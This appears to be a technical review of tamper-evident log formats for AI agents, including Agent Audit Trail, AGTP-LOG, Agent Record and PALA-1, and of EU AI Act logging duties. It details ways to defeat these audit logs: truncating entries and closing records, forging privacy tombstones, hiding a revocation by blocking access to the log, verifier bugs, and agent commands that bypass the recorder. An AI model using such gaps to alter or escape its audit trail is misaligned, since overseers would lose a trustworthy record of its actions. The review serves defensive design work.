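- 1F916 Protocol Project's *The Agent Record* (2026) describes logs of an agent's identity, history and stored memory. The revision of 12 August documents a registry already in use by more than 600 agents.
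- The draft on agent conversation records by Birkholz and colleagues defines a common format for prompts, replies, reasoning and tool calls. The February version expired on 29 August.
- Sparysh and Verteletskyi (2026), *PALA-1*, is a format for robots and other machines that can't reach a witness. The draft dates from September and is valid until 7 March 2027.

The table compares these drafts with the logs for models and with the SCITT architecture.

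| System | Who writes | Who signs | What protects the end | Independent witnesses | After key theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF model signing with Rekor | The publisher submits, Rekor adds | The publisher signs the model, Rekor signs checkpoints | Checkpoints and copies that others hold | Optional | Publisher's keys last only minutes; a stolen Rekor key would require a new log |
| Private Cloud Compute | Apple | Apple | Copies that researchers hold | None in Apple's announcement | A thief of the log key still can't run altered software |
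| SCITT (Birkholz and colleagues) | Issuers submit, the service adds | Issuers sign statements, the service signs receipts | Receipts and copies that others hold | Optional | The service may roll back and start again with a new key |
| Agent Audit Trail (Sharif) | The agent or a separate recorder | The agent or recorder, if anyone | A recommended closing record | Optional timestamps, no witness rule | The log can record a change of key |
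| AGTP-LOG (Hood) | The platform | The platform | Checkpoints that others hold | Optional, with the protocol still to come | Key rotation still to come |
| VAP (Kamimura) | The system that makes the decisions | The same system | Anchoring, which profiles "should consider" | Optional | Left to the systems that issue keys |
| Agent Record (1F916 Protocol Project) | The registry, for its agents | The registry signs checkpoints, agents can sign some entries | Checkpoints every five minutes | Required for the best verdict | A logged revocation separates earlier entries from later ones |
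| Conversation records (Birkholz and colleagues) | The recording tool | Whoever produces the record | One signature on the whole session | Optional, through a SCITT service | Depends on the SCITT service, if any |
| PALA-1 (Sparysh and Verteletskyi) | The device | Nobody | A copy of the newest hash outside the log | Optional, usually out of reach | Entries have no signing key to steal |

Only the Agent Record requires an independent witness for its best verdict. Mih's Checkpointed Local Log has a similar rule for any log described as witnessed. In most of the other designs, an operator can follow every mandatory rule and still show two customers different histories.

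Some drafts also overstate what their methods can do. Kamimura writes that Merkle proofs can show that no records are missing, but this holds only for entries the log writer committed to, not for actions the harness never recorded. Kamimura also suggests hourly anchoring as one option, which would leave thousands of entries exposed in a log that grows by one entry per second.

The draft on conversation records aims to assure readers that a recording matches the actual conversation. A signature around the whole session stops an outsider from cutting the end off a finished record. But it doesn't protect the record while the session is running, and anyone who holds the key can sign a shorter version.

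### A closing record for a truncated log

Sharif's Agent Audit Trail links its records in a hash chain. Each session should end with a closing record that contains the number of records and a hash over all their links. The draft's seven verification steps cover the links, timestamps, signatures and other fields, but none checks whether the closing record is present. If an attacker removes the closing record and entries 7 and 8 of the example run, the remaining records still pass all seven steps.

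The rule for crashes makes the attack more convincing. Under that rule, a monitoring system that finds a session without a closing record should write one itself, marking the session as failed and giving crash recovery as the trigger. An attacker who cuts the log to six entries and stops the agent could therefore get the monitoring system to add a closing record with a correct count and hash for the shortened log. Before writing the record, the monitoring system should compare the log with an outside checkpoint, and it should note in the record whether one was available.

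Sharif recommends storing the final hash in a separate append-only system. This would expose the removal of log entries after the hash is stored, but not their removal while the session is still running.

Erasure is another weak point. When privacy law requires an operator to delete a record, the operator replaces it with a "tombstone" that keeps the old record's identifier and hash. The next record still points to the old hash, so verifiers accept the break in the chain. The tombstone also keeps the old signature, which no longer matches the changed content, and the rules don't require a new one. Somebody with write access but no signing key could therefore replace an entry with a tombstone and cite a privacy request. Readers would see that a record had been removed, but they couldn't trust the stated reason or type of action. A signed entry at the end of the log, naming the deleted record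 and the person who ordered the deletion, would help.

Even an intact record would reveal little about the deletion in the example. To protect privacy, the format stores the tool's name and a hash of its parameters instead of the parameters themselves. An investigator can't read the command in the log, and can only check whether a command obtained elsewhere matches the hash.

The second version adds a useful rule for systems that the EU classes as high-risk. The recorder must log the decision to allow an action before the action changes anything outside the agent. Each record has a field that shows whether the recorder wrote it before or after the action. But the recorder fills in that field itself, so an outsider can confirm the order only if a checkpoint left the machine before the action.

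For agents with stronger forms of identity, Sharif recommends a separate recorder, such as a gateway, arguing that whoever runs it has no incentive to leave anything out. That is true when another company runs the gateway, but if the agent's operator runs it, the operator's incentives still apply.

### What AGTP-LOG leaves open

In Hood, the platform signs every entry, and only the platform can submit one. This prevents the agent from writing to the log directly, but it means the platform writes, signs and stores the whole record. The draft requires monitors to treat two different checkpoints for the same log size as evidence of misbehaviour, but it leaves the detailed rules for monitors, witnesses and changes to the platform's key to a future version. Hood recommends that users who worry about a compromised platform require witness signatures once those rules exist.

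Cutting off the end of this log could make a revoked agent appear valid. Suppose the platform registers an agent in entry 1 and revokes it in entry 8. A verifier following the draft's steps checks that the agent's registration is in the log but doesn't search for a later revocation, and the proof for entry 1 stays valid forever. If the log is unreachable, the verifier may also fall back on a stored proof and the last checkpoint it considers good. A network attacker can therefore block access to the log and keep the verifier relying on a checkpoint from before the revocation, unless the verifier checks the agent's status in some other way.

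The draft also contains a circular rule. An agent's identifier is the hash of its registration document. The platform must put the log's receipt into that document before computing the hash, but the log may accept an entry only if it already contains the hash. No platform can do both if the rule is read literally. The next revision could fix this by leaving the receipt out of the hashed part.

### Witness rules that came from bugs

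In the Agent Record design, a registry keeps a log for each agent and signs a checkpoint every five minutes. Witnesses countersign it and publish the result where the registry can't write. The 1F916 Protocol Project requires verification software to give one of four verdicts:

- *Witnessed* means that all proofs pass and that a witness whose key the verifier chose beforehand has confirmed that the log continues an earlier checkpoint.
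- *Consistent-unwitnessed* means that all proofs pass against a registry key the verifier already had, but no chosen witness has signed.
- *Unanchored* means that all proofs pass, but every key came from the file under test.
- *Diverged* means that a proof failed, a key was wrong, or a witness refused the checkpoint or saw a different one.

This is much more informative than a single "valid". If an operator sent six entries of the example run with a new key, the result would be "unanchored", even though every signature was correct.

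The distinction came from mistakes in the project's own software. Two outside reviewers examined the verifier within one day, and each found a case in which it checked a signature with a key taken from the file it was supposed to test. A forger could have included their own key. The project then found the same mistake in the command that its documentation recommended by default.

It also found an arithmetic error in the verifier. Some programming languages cut numbers down to 32 bits when they shift them, so 4,294,967,297 becomes 1. When a registry claimed that a log had that many entries, the verifier stopped before combining the old root with the new tree, but still reported success. A dishonest registry can exploit this by lying about the log's size, even though no agent will write four billion entries.

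The draft also forbids the verdict "witnessed" when it rests only on a witness's first signature for a log. A witness new to a log has no earlier checkpoint to compare the new one with, so its signature shows only that the registry signed the checkpoint. A registry could exploit this by renaming a log, and an attacker could do so by deleting the witness's stored state. The rule removes much of the danger from a witness that has lost its state, at least until that witness accepts a second checkpoint on the false branch.

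A verifier needs only one witness of its choice, so a customer and an insurer who rely on different witnesses can still both get the verdict "witnessed" for different branches. With a five-minute interval for checkpoints and another five minutes for witnesses, up to ten minutes of entries are also exposed, or 600 entries at one per second.

The six drafts' most detailed rules cover stolen keys. The log records every new, changed or revoked key, and each key comes with a statement of who holds it, such as the agent or the platform. An owner who has lost every key can recover the identity only through a backup arrangement that the log recorded before the loss. This prevents a thief from seamlessly taking over the identity by persuading the registry's staff. When a witness changes its key, both the old and the new key should sign the change.

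People can tell whether a signature came before or after a revocation only if a witnessed checkpoint covers it, although the project claims that anyone can always tell. A thief can still sign a separate document after the revocation and backdate it. The draft acknowledges that nobody can distinguish the thief's signatures from the agent's if they were made between the theft and the revocation.

As of the August revision, no outsider had built a verifier from the text alone. The project aimed for two outsiders to do so and get identical verdicts.

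### PALA-1 and machines without a witness

Sparysh and Verteletskyi designed PALA-1 for machines that can't send a checkpoint anywhere, because they are out of network range or policy forbids outside contact. They also wanted to spare small processors from signing every record. In their measurements on a workstation, signing a record took 45 to 61 times as long as hashing its header, and checking took 116 to 168 times as long. The difference matters for a robot that writes thousands of records in a session, but much less for an agent that makes a few tool calls a minute.

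Each record has a header of at least 156 bytes, which contains the hash of the previous header and a hash of the record's content. An auditor can check a million headers without a key or permission to read the content. The operator encrypts a record's content from the start and can later erase it by destroying the key. The header doesn't change, so the chain needs no exception like the one that weakens Agent Audit Trail.

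But if checking the chain requires no key, neither does forging it. Everything therefore depends on the anchor, a copy of the newest hash outside the log, for example in the operating system's password store. (The draft uses "anchor" for this local copy, though the machine's owner controls it.)

PALA-1 makes this dependence more explicit than most formats do. A verifier must report separately on whether the records are consistent with each other, whether any are missing, and whether they existed at a certain time. Without an anchor, it must report that it hasn't checked for missing records, and may never report a pass. Without a witness, it can't determine whether the records existed at the stated time.

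The published test data include removal of the last record, a case that Fernandez's 500 tampering attempts left out. If somebody drops the last of the test log's 12 records, the chain still passes, but the comparison with the anchor fails. In another test, the anchor is three records behind the log, and the verifier must report three unanchored records instead of a replaced history. This helps an investigator tell a crash from an attack, but it doesn't protect those three records. If the device last updated its anchor after entry 6 of the example run, an attacker can remove entries 7 and 8 and the log will still count as complete.

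Verteletskyi and three people who were then outside the project each wrote a verifier from the specification, and the results matched the published values after some corrections. One of the outsiders built extra attacks and found that the text and the sample code were inconsistent about logs without a proper first record. Few other agent logs have had this kind of testing. The connection to a SCITT service is less mature, because the team has tried it only with an emulator on its own computer.

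The format also makes some omissions visible. If the machine is too busy to keep every record, it must log how many it dropped and over what period. Each tool call has a start record and an end record, so a crash during a call leaves a start record without a matching end. But the recorder captures only calls that pass through it in a structured form. In a test with a popular agent program, the model and the program exchanged commands in ordinary text, the program ran them locally, and the log had no record of them.

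Sparysh and Verteletskyi say that the basic version, which they call "self-diagnostics", doesn't defend against the machine's owner, who controls both the log and the anchor. A hardware counter makes it harder for the owner to start a new log and pass it off as the original. Their strongest remedy is to publish the newest hash when the machine reconnects. If a robot has been offline for a week, the published hash proves that its records existed on the day it reconnected, but not that its owner left them unaltered during the week.

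### What does the EU AI Act require?

Several drafts are presented as ways to comply with Article 12 of the EU AI Act, under which high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial changes, and that help providers and users monitor the system. For remote biometric identification, the logs must also include specific details, such as the time of each use and the people who verified a match.

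Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention hashes, signatures, tamper evidence or outside witnesses, so an ordinary text file with the right contents could satisfy its wording. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use the systems to retain the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 21 gives authorities access on request. Article 15 requires systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. This is a reason to protect logs from intruders, but it doesn't address a provider that rewrites its own log.

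Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed these duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Several drafts misstate the AI Act. Kamimura lists tamper-evident storage among the requirements of Article 12, and Hood says the article requires cryptographically verifiable provenance. Sharif writes that logging must conform to recognised standards, a requirement that was in the Commission's 2021 proposal but not in the final article. Kamimura and Sharif also give the old starting date. Birkholz and colleagues are more careful in their draft on conversation records. Their list of rules that require protection against tampering includes the payment card industry's security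 standard and US rules for government cloud services, but not the AI Act.

Technical standards may eventually require more than the Act does. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been developing one for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. A provider that follows a standard the EU has formally adopted for the Act is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but it may also comply in another way. A customer or insurer who wants checkpoints from independent witnesses therefore can't rely on Article 12 and should require them in the contract.
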